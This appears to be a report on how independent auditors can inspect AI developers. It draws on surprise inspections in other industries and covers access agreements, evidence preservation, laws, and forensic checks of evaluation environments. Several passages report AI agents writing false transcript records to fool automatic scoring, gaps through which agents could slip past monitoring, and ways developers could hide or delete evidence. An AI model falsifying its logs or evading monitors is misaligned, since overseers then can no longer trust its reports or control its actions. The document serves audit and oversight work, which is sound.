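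The monitors probably gave correct readings, but on days when the air was cleaner than usual. Some of the measures that made those days cleaner were legitimate. For example, local governments issue public warnings on high-pollution days, asking people to drive less and save energy, and they were about 10% more likely to issue one when the monitors were running. An AI developer could similarly remind everyone of the security policy on the morning of an audit, and an auditor who checked only for false records would find nothing wrong.

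More frequent measurement seems to have helped even though the dates were still public. Around sites that measured every third day, the gap was under 0.3% and could have been due to chance. However, the EPA tended to put these sites in more polluted places, so the comparison is imperfect. Zou also still found a response at those far from a daily monitor. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a site cost about $21,000 a year on the six-day schedule and $41,000 with daily measurement.

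Daily measurement is less reliable if the inspected party runs the equipment, because it can switch the equipment off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, examined a monitor in Jersey City that took a third fewer samples on days with pollution alerts. They then tested more than 1,300 monitors across the United States and found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. An AI developer could leave gaps in its own monitoring logs in the same way, so auditors should check when the gaps occur as well as how many there are.

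### Surprise visits to hospitals

Hospitals provide evidence on what happens after a surprise inspection begins. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, inspects them without warning every 18 to 36 months, and a hospital that does badly can lose its accreditation. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during the inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before and after it. The data covered about 1.7 million admissions at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012, all of patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people.

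| | Died within 30 days, inspection week | Died within 30 days, other weeks | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals | 7.03% | 7.21% | −0.12 points (−0.22 to −0.01) |
| Major teaching hospitals | 5.93% | 6.41% | −0.38 points (−0.74 to −0.03) |

The effect is small, and the confidence intervals come close to zero. To check whether chance could explain it, Barnett and colleagues shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times. The real decrease was larger than 99.5% of those found with shuffled dates.

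Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny* that the improvement faded soon after the inspectors left. The improvement is hard to attribute to what they were checking, because rates of hospital infections, pressure ulcers and most other safety measures stayed about the same. The researchers think doctors and nurses were simply more alert when someone was watching, but did not observe this directly.

Even a surprise visit doesn't show an inspector an ordinary week. Staff can't prepare for it, but they still change their behavior once the inspector arrives. An AI auditor who arrives unannounced should expect staff to handle alerts more carefully from that morning on, and should give more weight to how they handled the previous month's alerts.

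A Danish trial found no real difference between announced and unannounced hospital visits. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, invited all 30 of the country's public hospitals, and 23 took part. The researchers randomly assigned 12 to an unannounced visit and 11 to an announced one. They gave every hospital a date for a meeting with its management, so all of them expected inspectors two days before that meeting. At the hospitals in the unannounced group, the inspectors came about three months earlier than expected.

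The teams scored each department on 113 indicators, making 16,202 measurements. The researchers had expected problems in about 5% of measurements at announced visits and 10% at unannounced ones, but found them in 3.5% and 4.0%. After adjustment, the difference was 0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.3 to 2.5). The trial can't rule out a small effect, but it does rule out the five-point gap the researchers had expected.

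However, the hospitals had little reason to prepare, because the researchers had agreed to keep the results private and not to let them affect anyone's accreditation. Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge that managers in the announced group may have chosen to do nothing. If so, the trial compared two groups of unprepared hospitals. By contrast, an earlier Australian pilot that they cite indicated that more organisations would fail to reach the accreditation threshold when inspected at short notice than in their previous inspection.

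### Drug factories abroad

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has usually inspected American factories without warning but told foreign ones in advance, often by weeks. This difference seems to offer a good way to test the effect of notice. RAPS's *Unannounced FDA inspections have started in India, not China* reports that Congress was worried about the difference and directed the agency to try unannounced visits in India and then China. Citeline's *US FDA Takes A Scientific Look At Hot-Button Issue* reported that the agency was planning a controlled statistical comparison of the two kinds of visit. A short search found no published result.

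The FDA announced in May 2025 that it would extend unannounced inspections beyond the two pilot countries anyway (*FDA Announces Expanded Use of Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities*). Xtalks' *Unannounced FDA Inspections Expand Abroad* adds that the agency had found more than twice as many serious deficiencies at foreign sites as at domestic ones, even with advance notice. That may show that foreign factories have more problems, but it doesn't show the effect of notice, because the factories differ in many other ways. The comparison is also uncertain, because a US Government Accountability Office report, as summarised by the trade publication DCAT Value Chain Insights, found similar levels of deficiencies at home and abroad.

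There is better evidence on how often to inspect. RAPS also covered a study of FDA drug-quality inspections from 2012 to 2022, led by Duke University economist Emily Cuddy. The longer a factory had gone without an inspection, the less well it followed the rules. This is only a correlation, and it differs from the pattern in the nursing homes, which increased their effort as the next inspection approached. One possible reason for the difference is that nursing homes could expect inspectors about once a year, whereas a factory whose inspection has been put off may not expect one soon.

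### Why notice mattered in some places and not in others

Differences in the stakes explain much of the disagreement between these studies. Counties close to the pollution limit faced costly restrictions, and their air improved most on monitored days. Sites with no legal limit showed no such pattern, and neither did the Danish hospitals, which had nothing at stake. So if an AI developer and an auditor try surprise visits, agree to keep the results private, and find no difference from scheduled visits, they will have learned little about what happens when a release or a contract depends on the outcome.

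The effect of notice also depends on how quickly someone can change the thing being inspected. Zou found the largest gaps in places with many wood-product manufacturers, which pollute heavily and often run below full capacity, so they can cut back for a day. At an AI company, an engineer can raise monitoring from 10% of agent activity to 100% in a few minutes. Notice could affect such settings much more than the 1.6% in the pollution data, although no measurement confirms this.

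The studies' findings also depend on how their data were collected. Zou used satellite data and Barnett and colleagues used death records, both of which are recorded whether or not an inspector is present. The Danish researchers had only the inspectors' scores. Their comparison could not show whether the presence of inspectors made staff more careful, because inspectors were present in both groups. An AI auditor needs a record that continues between visits. The closest equivalent to satellite data is probably a cloud provider's record of what the developer's machines were doing, or a log whose hashes the auditor receives every week.

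When auditors can choose how much notice to give, the pollution results suggest saving surprise visits for periods when the developer has most to lose, such as the weeks before a major release or after an incident. Developers will also find visits most inconvenient at those times.

### The objections to surprise visits

Charnock and colleagues see the appeal of unannounced visits but raise several objections. A developer needs time to vet the auditors, prepare company laptops, arrange supervision and set up access to its systems. Staff have to be free for interviews at short notice, and the company might have to pause or modify a large training run. Developers may therefore refuse such visits while they are voluntary. Surprise may also add little when inspectors are checking things that are hard to alter in advance.

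The practical objections apply mostly to auditors the developer doesn't already know. A developer could vet a small group of auditors once, sign the terms, and keep their laptops and accounts ready, so that only the date and subject of each visit remain secret. Other industries have had mixed results with surprise visits. The inspectors in the Danish trial reported no trouble finding data or staff and positive feedback from the hospitals, though hospital wards have fewer trade secrets to protect than AI laboratories. The FDA long avoided surprise visits abroad because transport was unreliable and inspectors need an escort in some restricted economic zones, according to FDAnews' *FDA Begins Unannounced Inspections in India* (2022). An AI company's escort rule could cause the same problem if the escort's manager hears about the visit first.

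Australia chose a compromise after a trial in 2017, making short-notice assessment compulsory for all its hospitals, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*. Short notice can mean 48 hours, which is too little time to retrain a hospital's nurses. A developer could easily change a configuration file in that time, so the compromise would suit software less well. It could still work for interviews, or for records that the developer has already committed to.

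The objection about targets that are hard to alter is valid, and an auditor can use it to decide where a surprise inspection is worth the trouble. The times below are rough estimates.

| What the auditor wants to check | How fast a developer could alter it | Value of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring coverage and network rules | Minutes | High |
| Which model is answering | Minutes to hours | High |
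| How staff handle alerts | Hours | High at first, then falls as word spreads |
| What staff say in interviews | Days | Moderate |
| Old log entries whose hashes the auditor holds | Practically impossible without detection | Low |
| Model files with a hash commitment | Practically impossible without detection | Low |

A good baseline therefore reduces the need for surprise, but only for stored files and records. For example, an auditor may be willing to give notice before checking a committed model file, but not before checking which model is running.

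Getting developers to agree to surprise visits is harder. An auditor who insists on surprise may get no access at all, and a scheduled visit is better than none. One possible compromise is to announce the visit but not its subject. The developer then knows that auditors will come in the second week of June, but not whether they will look at network rules, alert handling or a particular team's agents, so it would have to clean up everything to be safe.

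### The case for staying

Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous inspection mainly because AI companies change so fast that the findings of a three-week visit can soon be out of date. Auditors who stay can follow these changes, start work on an incident without negotiating a new agreement, and check whether a fix still works months later. They also come to know the systems, which can save time. In the investigation at OpenAI, the two sides planned two days on site but needed six, partly because the evaluators had to go back with questions and ask for better data.

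Staying on site also helps a team detect alterations. A developer that wants to look better than it is must keep up the pretence every day, while the team attends meetings and reads messages from staff who may not know about it. The team also learns how the site normally runs, which gives it a rough baseline, so it will notice if monitoring suddenly improves in the week before a board meeting.

Evidence from China gives some support to continuous measurement in general. *Informed Enforcement* reports that when the central government introduced real-time air monitors, officials enforced the rules against local firms more often and chose their targets better, and pollution fell. This is better evidence than the lack of a gap at Zou's daily sites, which shows only that nobody was timing pollution around a monitoring schedule. The air there could have been equally dirty every day.

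Continuous inspection is expensive, and few people are qualified to do it. Auditors who work alongside a developer's team for a long time may also start to see things its way. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* examines the private firms that operate Chinese cities' pollution monitors, and finds a clear drop in pollution around the time when a city signs related contracts with the firm assigned to it. The title suggests that cities use these contracts to influence the firms. AI evaluators would face a similar conflict if a developer they inspect also pays them for other work. Charnock and colleagues suggest that auditors who don't work at the developer should periodically review the embedded team's findings.

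If auditors can't open the system where a violation occurred, the detection probability in the arithmetic above is zero, whether they stay for one day or 250. A permanent team with narrow access could therefore miss something that a short visit with wide access would find. According to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluators who worked on site at OpenAI could not query the model involved in the incident or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

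Where continuous inspection isn't possible yet, Charnock and colleagues recommend regular visits of flexible length, with extra ones after important events. They leave random spot checks out of this interim plan, although they warn that a predictable schedule gives developers time to prepare. This omission is strange, because a few random visits would add more to a regular schedule than to any other arrangement. The nursing-home estimates also suggest that an auditor could get some of the benefit by changing the dates of visits it already planned to make.

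A resident team also needs to be somewhat unpredictable, because a handful of people can examine only a small part of a large company each day. It could pick a system to examine at random each morning. But the developer supplies the team's laptops and may, for good security reasons, record what the team opens. Staff who can read those records would learn what the auditors are interested in, perhaps before the auditors have found anything. The agreement should therefore limit who can see the records and bar the teams under inspection from seeing them until the auditors have finished.

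## Gaining entry and securing evidence

A surprise visit only works if the auditor can start on arrival. If an auditor turns up unannounced on a Monday morning but gets a working laptop only on Thursday afternoon, the developer has effectively had more than three days' notice. A visit announced on Friday evening for Monday morning, with the auditor's accounts ready, would have given the developer less time, most of it over a weekend.

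Arranging vetting, laptops and supervision can account for the entire delay. Charnock and colleagues raise these requirements as an obstacle to surprise visits, but nearly all of this work can happen months before a visit.

Auditors in other industries often have a legal right to enter the facilities they audit. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed audit systems in fields such as finance, environmental protection and health care, and found that all of them gave auditors some form of access to confidential information, such as a right to enter a facility and inspect its records. Outsiders who wanted to examine AI products had struggled to get access. Until the law changes, AI auditors mostly have to secure access by contract.

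### What to agree beforehand

An agreement that allows for surprise visits should settle at least five things:

- *Cleared staff.* The developer vets a pool of perhaps eight people, who sign the confidentiality terms once. Any of them can then come, so one person's illness doesn't delay the visit.
- *Standing accounts.* Each person has an account that can read logs, settings and monitoring data but not change them. They should log in on random days throughout the year, which keeps the accounts working and means that a login doesn't signal an inspection.
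- *Managed devices.* The developer supplies laptops that it controls, and someone keeps them updated. A laptop that has sat in a cupboard for six months may need half a day of security updates.
- *A named contact.* This person, or one of two deputies, must have the authority to open doors and give orders to engineers, and should not belong to a team under inspection.
- *A duty to suspend deletion.* The developer stops automatic deletion on listed systems when a defined event occurs.

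The agreement can't list every system in advance, so Charnock and colleagues would let evaluators request more access during the assessment. They would have the developer agree unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share. They acknowledge that these requests can delay a review. A deadline would help, for example two hours for a listed system and one working day for anything else.

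An AI contract could copy two rules from the US nuclear regulator. Section 50.70 of its regulations requires a power plant to give resident inspectors, and others the regulator has identified in advance, the same immediate access that regular employees have, once they have shown identification and passed the usual safety and security checks. Plant staff also may not tell others on site that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

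The duty to suspend deletion often needs to start before the auditor arrives. Suppose a developer keeps network logs for 14 days, notices an incident on 1 May and lets the auditor in on 15 May. By then the system has automatically deleted every entry from before 1 May, including any that show what led up to the incident. If the developer suspends deletion on the day it notices the incident, the entries from 17 April onwards survive. For a random spot check, the duty can begin when the auditor arrives at reception.

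A developer can't keep everything forever. Storage costs money, privacy law limits how long a company may hold personal data, and some customer contracts forbid storage altogether. The agreement should therefore name the systems it covers, such as evaluation environments, agent transcripts and the relevant teams' chat channels, and say when normal deletion can resume.

### The first hours

Some evidence lasts for years and some disappears within minutes. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002), a guide for computer-security incidents, recommends starting with whatever will vanish soonest, such as the contents of a computer's memory, and leaving disks and backups until later. An auditor also has to deal with automatic deletion and with staff who know that an inspection has begun. A workable order is:

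1. *Record the time of notice.* Write down when the developer learned of the visit, who heard first, and when working access began. Compare each system's clock with a reliable one. If a server's clock runs seven minutes fast, a deletion it logged at 9:05 took place at 8:58, before the auditor reached reception at nine.
2. *Stop automatic deletion.* Export the retention settings before anyone changes them, because the old settings are evidence too. Clean-up jobs that remove finished sandboxes and chat messages that expire need the same treatment as logs.
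3. *Copy the logs most likely to be overwritten.* Many logs have a maximum size, and new entries replace the oldest ones. A log that holds 50 gigabytes and grows by 10 gigabytes an hour contains five hours of history. An auditor who reaches it at two in the afternoon will find nothing from before nine.
4. *Image selected systems.* An image is an exact copy of a disk, including the space that deleted files used to occupy, so it can sometimes recover them. On modern solid-state drives the deleted data may already be gone. The auditor hashes each image at once, and both sides sign the list of hashes.
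5. *Seal what cannot be copied.* For a room, a server rack or a laptop, the auditor uses a numbered seal that shows tampering, and photographs it. For stored data, an administrator can make the files read-only and remove everyone's permission to change that setting.
6. *Note every delay or refusal with its stated reason.* This runs alongside all the other steps.

The lifetimes below are rough estimates, and an auditor should replace them with the developer's real settings before the first visit.

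| Evidence | How long it may last | Action on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and running programs | Until someone restarts the machine or closes the sandbox | Copy before any restart |
| Finished sandboxes | Minutes to days | Stop the clean-up job |
| Logs with a maximum size | Hours to days | Copy early |
| Expiring chat messages | Hours to weeks | Suspend expiry, then export |
| Logs that expire by date | Weeks to months | Suspend deletion, copy later |
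| Saved versions of the model | Months or more | Hash in place |

One person can't do all this in a morning, and METR sent only one to its pilot at Anthropic. In a team of three, one person can keep the record and deal with the named contact, another can handle deletion and logs, and the third can make the images.

Auditors should secure more material than they expect to read, because copying usually costs much less than analysis. Charnock and colleagues report that the evaluators at OpenAI reviewed roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. The evaluators had to use AI agents for much of the analysis, and these agents were often unreliable and used about $400,000 in API credits. Any material that nobody preserved on the first day would have been unavailable later.

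If the developer objects to copies leaving the building, the auditor can leave them in sealed storage on site and take away only the hashes, as with the baseline. An independent company could also hold the copies. Contracts sometimes restrict note-taking, so the auditor should confirm beforehand that they still allow recording hashes, times and refusals.

Brezinski and Killalea advise investigators to bring their own programs rather than trust those on the machine they are examining, which someone may have altered. If the developer refuses to let outsiders run software on its live systems, its engineer can type commands that the auditor chooses, with the screen recorded. The auditor can then check the output against records from another system, such as the cloud provider's.

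The record of a refusal should be short and factual, such as "10:20, asked for the agents' network logs. 10:35, head of security refused, citing customer data. 14:10, received logs with customer names removed." The delay may be innocent, but if the logs have a gap at 11:00, the auditor will want to know that they did not yet have access to the logs at that time.

### Seals and deleted messages in competition inspections

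The European Commission has more experience than most at securing evidence from unwilling companies. Under Regulation 1/2003, its inspectors can enter a business without warning to look for evidence of a cartel. They may examine and copy records, seal rooms and files, and ask staff for explanations. The Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its annual turnover for obstruction, which includes breaking a seal, even through negligence.

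In May 2006, European Commission inspectors at the Munich offices of E.ON Energie, a German energy company, locked the documents they had collected in a room overnight and put a plastic seal across the door. The seal was designed to show the word "VOID" if anyone peeled it off, even if they stuck it back on. The next morning the word was visible. E.ON denied opening the door and suggested other causes, including vibration and a strong cleaning product. The Commission had an expert test the seal, rejected these explanations and in 2008 fined the company €38 million, about 0.14% of its turnover. The EU's courts upheld the fine.

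The Commission did not have to prove that anyone had entered the room or taken a document. This rule helps inspectors because a person who breaks a seal will probably also hide what they did next. An AI contract could apply the same rule to sealed storage, making the developer responsible for any broken seal or changed hash without requiring the auditor to show what is missing. The seal would need to be reliable, since the developer might claim that it was damaged innocently, for example by a cleaner.

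A November 2009 inspection of the Czech energy group EPH in Prague is closer to what an AI auditor might meet. Inspectors asked the company to block several email accounts. On the second day they discovered that someone had changed the password to one account so that its owner could get back in. They also learned that an employee had asked the IT department to divert incoming messages away from blocked accounts. The Commission fined the group €2.5 million in 2012. The inspectors found out because they checked whether the block still worked. An AI auditor who has suspended deletion should likewise check each morning that it is still off, since an administrator can turn it back on as quickly as it was turned off.

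When the Commission inspected several fragrance companies in March 2023, a senior employee of International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF) who had learned of the inspection deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor. The inspectors discovered the deletion when they reviewed the employee's phone. Because IFF then cooperated and helped recover the messages, the Commission halved the fine to €15.9 million, or 0.15% of turnover.

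Halving the fine gives a company a reason to help after one of its employees has panicked. The case also shows why an auditor needs access to phones and chat accounts as well as servers. AI developers' staff may use personal phones for work, so this is a lot to ask of them, and the agreement should specify which devices it covers. If it doesn't cover a phone, the other people in the conversation may still have the messages.

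### Advance warning at Upper Big Branch

In the United States, the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 gives inspectors the right to enter any mine, requires them to fully inspect each underground mine at least four times a year, and forbids advance notice of safety inspections. Anyone who gives such notice faces up to six months in prison, a fine of up to $1,000, or both.

On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Federal investigators found that the operator, a subsidiary of Massey Energy, had routinely warned its crews about inspections. Guards at the gate announced inspectors over the radio, and staff passed the message underground. While the inspectors travelled to the working areas, crews had time to hang ventilation curtains, spread the powdered rock that keeps coal dust from exploding, or stop work.

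The inspectors' visits had not stopped this practice. Much of the evidence came from miners and guards, who described it to investigators after the disaster. The mine's security chief, Hughie Elbert Stover, had told investigators that the company forbade such warnings, but his own guards testified at his trial that he had told them to give the warnings. He had also ordered a subordinate to dispose of thousands of pages of security records.

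A court sentenced Stover to three years in prison for lying to investigators and trying to destroy the records. That was six times the maximum sentence for giving advance notice of an inspection. The mine's superintendent, Gary May, pleaded guilty to conspiring to impede the safety agency, including through the warnings, and received 21 months. The 1977 law's penalty for advance notice had evidently not deterred anyone at the mine.

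At Upper Big Branch, warnings reached the crews before the inspectors did. After the explosion there, the agency's inspectors began some surprise inspections by taking control of a mine's phones so that nobody could call the crews. An AI auditor can't do this at a company where everyone has a phone and several chat applications. It can ask the developer to forbid staff from announcing a visit, interview people separately about when they heard, and compare their answers with the recorded time of notice. It can also start with the system that someone could change fastest. With a standing account, for example, it can open the monitoring settings before reaching the front desk.

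### Legal powers over AI developers in December 2026

No AI-specific law gives an outside auditor powers over a developer's laboratory like those a mine inspector has over a mine, though EU law comes closest.

| Rules | Physical entry | Entry without notice | Penalty for obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, powers over general-purpose models | No express right | No | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
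| EU market surveillance rules, for AI products | Yes | Yes | Mostly set by each country |
| Illinois SB 315 | No right, though the developer may require the audit to take place on its premises | No | No separate offence; up to $1 million, then $3 million, for related violations |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | No | None for turning an auditor away |
| White House accord | No | No | None |

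The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) treats models and finished products differently. For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from the developer. If these are insufficient, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself. It can appoint independent experts to help and request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. The Commission has been able to enforce these provisions since August 2026.

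The request under Article 92 must give reasons and set a deadline, so the developer always has notice. Neither article mentions entering a building. Article 101 sets fines for refusing access or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, with a ceiling three times as high as the one for obstructing a competition inspection. Even with these fines, a developer would have time to prepare what the Commission sees.

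Article 74 of the EU AI Act applies the EU's general market surveillance regulation (2019/1020) to AI systems, meaning finished products. Article 14 of that regulation requires member states to let their authorities enter business premises and carry out unannounced on-site inspections. An inspector could use these powers to enter a developer's European office over a product on sale. The powers would not cover an office in San Francisco, and they are poorly suited to inspecting a model that a company uses only in its own research there.

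Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. From 2028, it requires annual audits of developers that make the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The auditor must receive "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. But the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking, copying and removal. An auditor may therefore spend weeks in the building without any right to enter a particular room.

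The Illinois act also has no provision on unannounced visits and no general duty to suspend deletion. From January 2027, large developers must give the state three named contacts, but these are for inquiries from government bodies. An auditor would have to ask for named contacts in its contract.

Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Illinois act (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The act penalizes failing to have the required audit and making certain false or misleading statements. Withholding materials needed for the audit might count as failing to have it, but the text doesn't settle this. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million. That is 0.2% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, and 0.002% for one with $50 billion, a far smaller share than E.ON or IFF paid.

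The Illinois General Assembly may have done more for detection by protecting whistleblowers. The act bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing safety risks who report a violation to the Attorney General. At the Upper Big Branch mine, guards and miners exposed the advance warnings of inspections. Their equivalents at an AI company, such as a receptionist or a network engineer, may fall outside this protection and have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

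California's SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, set up a state registry and a voluntary state credential for AI auditors but do not require developers to obtain an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). A developer that turns an auditor away therefore does not breach any audit requirement in these laws. From 2029, auditors must register before doing certain audits and must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. A digest of AB 1405 published by CalMatters describes a power to investigate violations and remove auditors from the register.

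California may go further. Mondaq reports that an executive order of 18 September brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year and raises the possibility of placing state-credentialed verifiers inside AI companies. California has yet to write the rules that would determine whether these verifiers could arrive unannounced or demand that a developer stop deleting records.

The voluntary White House accord does not establish a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Its signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", in the text reproduced by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

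General criminal law partly fills the gap when the inspector works for a government. In the US, destroying or falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation carries a sentence of up to 20 years in prison. The staged servers led to a guilty plea for conspiracy to obstruct justice, but that case involved a federal inspection. Deceiving a private auditor under a voluntary agreement probably would not usually count as the same crime.

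A private auditor therefore has to write its own consequences for refusal or delay into the contract. The contract could treat an unexplained refusal as a failed check, extend the visit by the length of any delay, and let the auditor publish the refusal. Under the White House accord, each signatory promised to designate an independent board committee that receives reports from external auditors. An auditor could ask for the right to contact that committee on the day of a refusal, while the logs still exist.

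## Checking an evaluation environment for changes

After securing the evidence, the auditor must work out whether and when anyone altered the evaluation environment. No single check can settle this. A fingerprint can reveal a changed file but not a deleted test run, while an engineer may remember a run that left no file. The auditor compares files first because it is quick and the differences help the auditor decide what to ask about later.

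The examples below concern an invented developer that learns of an inspection on 1 June and gives the auditor working access on 15 June.

### Comparing the environment with its baseline

If the auditor holds hash commitments from March, they can hash the files again to quickly find which ones have changed. The auditor then compares the old and new contents line by line. The number of changed lines is a poor guide to importance, because a routine library update may change thousands of lines without affecting any test, while one new line in the scoring code may turn failures into passes.

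The auditor should also list everything the environment contains now, because a manifest covers only the files that existed when someone wrote it. Suppose the March manifest lists 212 files and the June environment has 219. All 212 fingerprints can match while the seven new files change how the tests run.

Documented settings can differ from what a system does, so the auditor should also test their effect. It can start a sandbox and try to reach a harmless outside address that the network rules should block, or carry out a marked test action and see whether the monitor records it. METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents in the summer of 2026. They estimated that the monitor could cover 75% to 94% of agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models, and 99.2% for its internal coding agents (Constantin, 2026, *Agents could have slipped past the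 OpenAI monitoring system*).

An auditor who ran the estimate in both March and June could spot a jump in coverage. But with a range as wide as 75% to 94%, the auditor might miss a real rise from 80% to 90%.

An auditor without a baseline can look for other copies of the environment, such as a backup or another team's version. Outside partners may also still have what they delivered months ago. Anthropic, for example, works with a company called Irregular on cybersecurity evaluations.

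Like any comparison of two snapshots, this one misses changes made before the first or reversed before the second. It also can't show which environment the developer's researchers used.

### Building a timeline around the date of notice

Change histories cover the time between the two dates. Software teams usually keep their code in a version control system, which stores every change with its author, date and a short explanation. Cloud providers log changes to settings, build servers log each new container image, and ticketing systems store the requests that led to the work. The auditor merges these records into one timeline and marks when anyone at the company first heard about the inspection.

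| Date | Event | Where the auditor found it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An engineer asks for wider monitoring | Ticketing system |
| 1 June, 11:20 | The head of policy learns of the inspection | Auditor's record of notice |
| 1 June, 16:45 | Someone raises monitoring from 10% to 100% | Cloud provider's log |
| 3 June | Someone deletes 110 GB of transcripts | Storage records |
| 9 June | The build server makes a new sandbox image | Build log |
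| 15 June | The auditor gets working access | Auditor's record of notice |

The new image is little cause for suspicion if the team has made one in the second week of every month since January. The monitoring change looks more suspicious because it came five and a half hours after the notice. The ticket from 12 May could be an innocent explanation, but someone chose that afternoon to act on a request that had waited almost three weeks. The auditor should ask who did so and what prompted them.

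The auditor can also count the changes made after the notice and compare them with the busiest earlier fortnight. This is fairer than comparing them with the average, because engineers work in bursts, especially before a release. Suppose engineers made 156 changes in the 26 weeks before the notice, an average of 12 per fortnight, and 21 in the fortnight after it. If changes arrived at random at the old rate, a fortnight would contain 21 or more only about 1% of the time. But if the busiest earlier fortnight had 24 changes, 21 would not be unusual.

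An auditor usually learns more from what the changes affected than from how many there were. If only 4 of the 156 earlier changes concerned monitoring, but 5 of the 21 later ones did, the auditor should read those five first.

Honest developers also make changes during an inspection. Constantin reports that OpenAI's staff already knew about one gap in their monitoring when the review began, and closed it while the evaluators were there. The gap had left about 10% of the coding agents' eligible traffic unmonitored from May to July. METR (2026) reports that a bug its evaluator found at Anthropic was fixed in less than 24 hours. Both repairs would fall in the suspicious part of a timeline, and an inspector would need the earlier discussion of the gap, or the evaluator's notes, to explain them.

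Some records have no dates. The transcripts that OpenAI supplied for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators estimated those times, then checked their method against exact times that OpenAI had retrieved for 20 actions. An auditor can estimate and check missing times in the same way, though an error of a few hours could make a change that came after the notice of inspection appear to have come before it, or the reverse.

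A timeline misses changes that no system recorded, such as an edit made by hand on a running machine. Its dates can also be false, because many version control entries take them from the engineer's own computer. The auditor should therefore ask for the server's record of when each change arrived.

### Looking for gaps in the logs

Deleting entries from a log often leaves a visible gap. In some logs the entries are numbered, so if 5,017 is followed by 5,090, 72 entries are missing. Other logs contain a routine message at fixed intervals. If the message appears every minute, a full day should have 1,440 of them, so a day with 1,310 is missing 130.

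The auditor then needs to know how often the log had gaps before anyone expected an inspection. Five short gaps in June are unremarkable if April and May had five each. If the only long gap in six months covers the evening of 1 June, the auditor should look at other logs for the same hours. A power failure would interrupt all the logs on a machine, whereas a deletion may affect only one.

Even a cooperative developer may be unable to explain every gap. METR found that most of the Hugging Face transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because containers had reset and wiped recent history. Many agents also stopped running at about the same time early on 12 July, and the investigators never learned why.

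The investigators found a good way to estimate how much was missing. The agents had left messages for one another on an improvised message board, and OpenAI had supplied a copy of the board separately from the transcripts. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts held a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of it.

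An auditor could use this method wherever the same event should appear in two records. A sample of 100 events gives only a rough answer. If the auditor finds 90 of them in the second record, the true share could plausibly be from 83% to 94%. The sample also can't include events missing from both records.

Searching for gaps won't reveal a false entry that is in sequence. Roughly 7% of the transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation contained false records of what an agent had done, which the AI agents had created to fool the automatic scoring of their task. In one transcript, a command that should have printed one word appeared to print another. All the falsifications that METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

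David Rein of METR argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (2026) that if an AI system might be an adversary, its transcripts and reasoning are untrusted input, and the tools that record and display them need the same protection as other critical security systems. He adds that current systems still seem fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers. Even so, an auditor who finds a false log entry can no longer assume that a person wrote it, and has to check whether an AI agent could have written to that log before accusing the developer.

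### Matching claimed runs against other records

Running a large model uses chips, storage and network capacity, and each leaves its own records. An auditor can use these records to check how many tests a developer ran.

Suppose the invented developer says that it ran an evaluation 40 times in April. Each run used 8 chips for 3 hours and saved 2 GB of transcripts, so the total should be

40 × 8 × 3 = 960 chip-hours, and 40 × 2 = 80 GB

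On 15 June the auditor finds 80 GB of transcripts, as the developer said. However, the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, recorded 2,300 chip-hours for this evaluation in April, enough for about 96 runs at 24 chip-hours each. The storage records show 190 GB of transcripts until 3 June, enough for 95 runs. Two separate records therefore suggest about 55 runs that the developer did not mention, and someone deleted 110 GB of transcripts two days after the notice.

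The developer may reply that a bug crashed those runs and an engineer deleted the useless files. The auditor can test this by checking how long the jobs lasted. Crashed runs usually stop early, so the explanation would be hard to believe if 55 jobs all ran for the full three hours. If most of the unexplained time came from a few hundred jobs that stopped within minutes, the developer is probably telling the truth, though it would still need to explain the storage figure.

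The same comparison can expose invented results. If a developer reports 40 runs but the records show only enough chip time for 12, the developer needs to explain where the other 28 took place.

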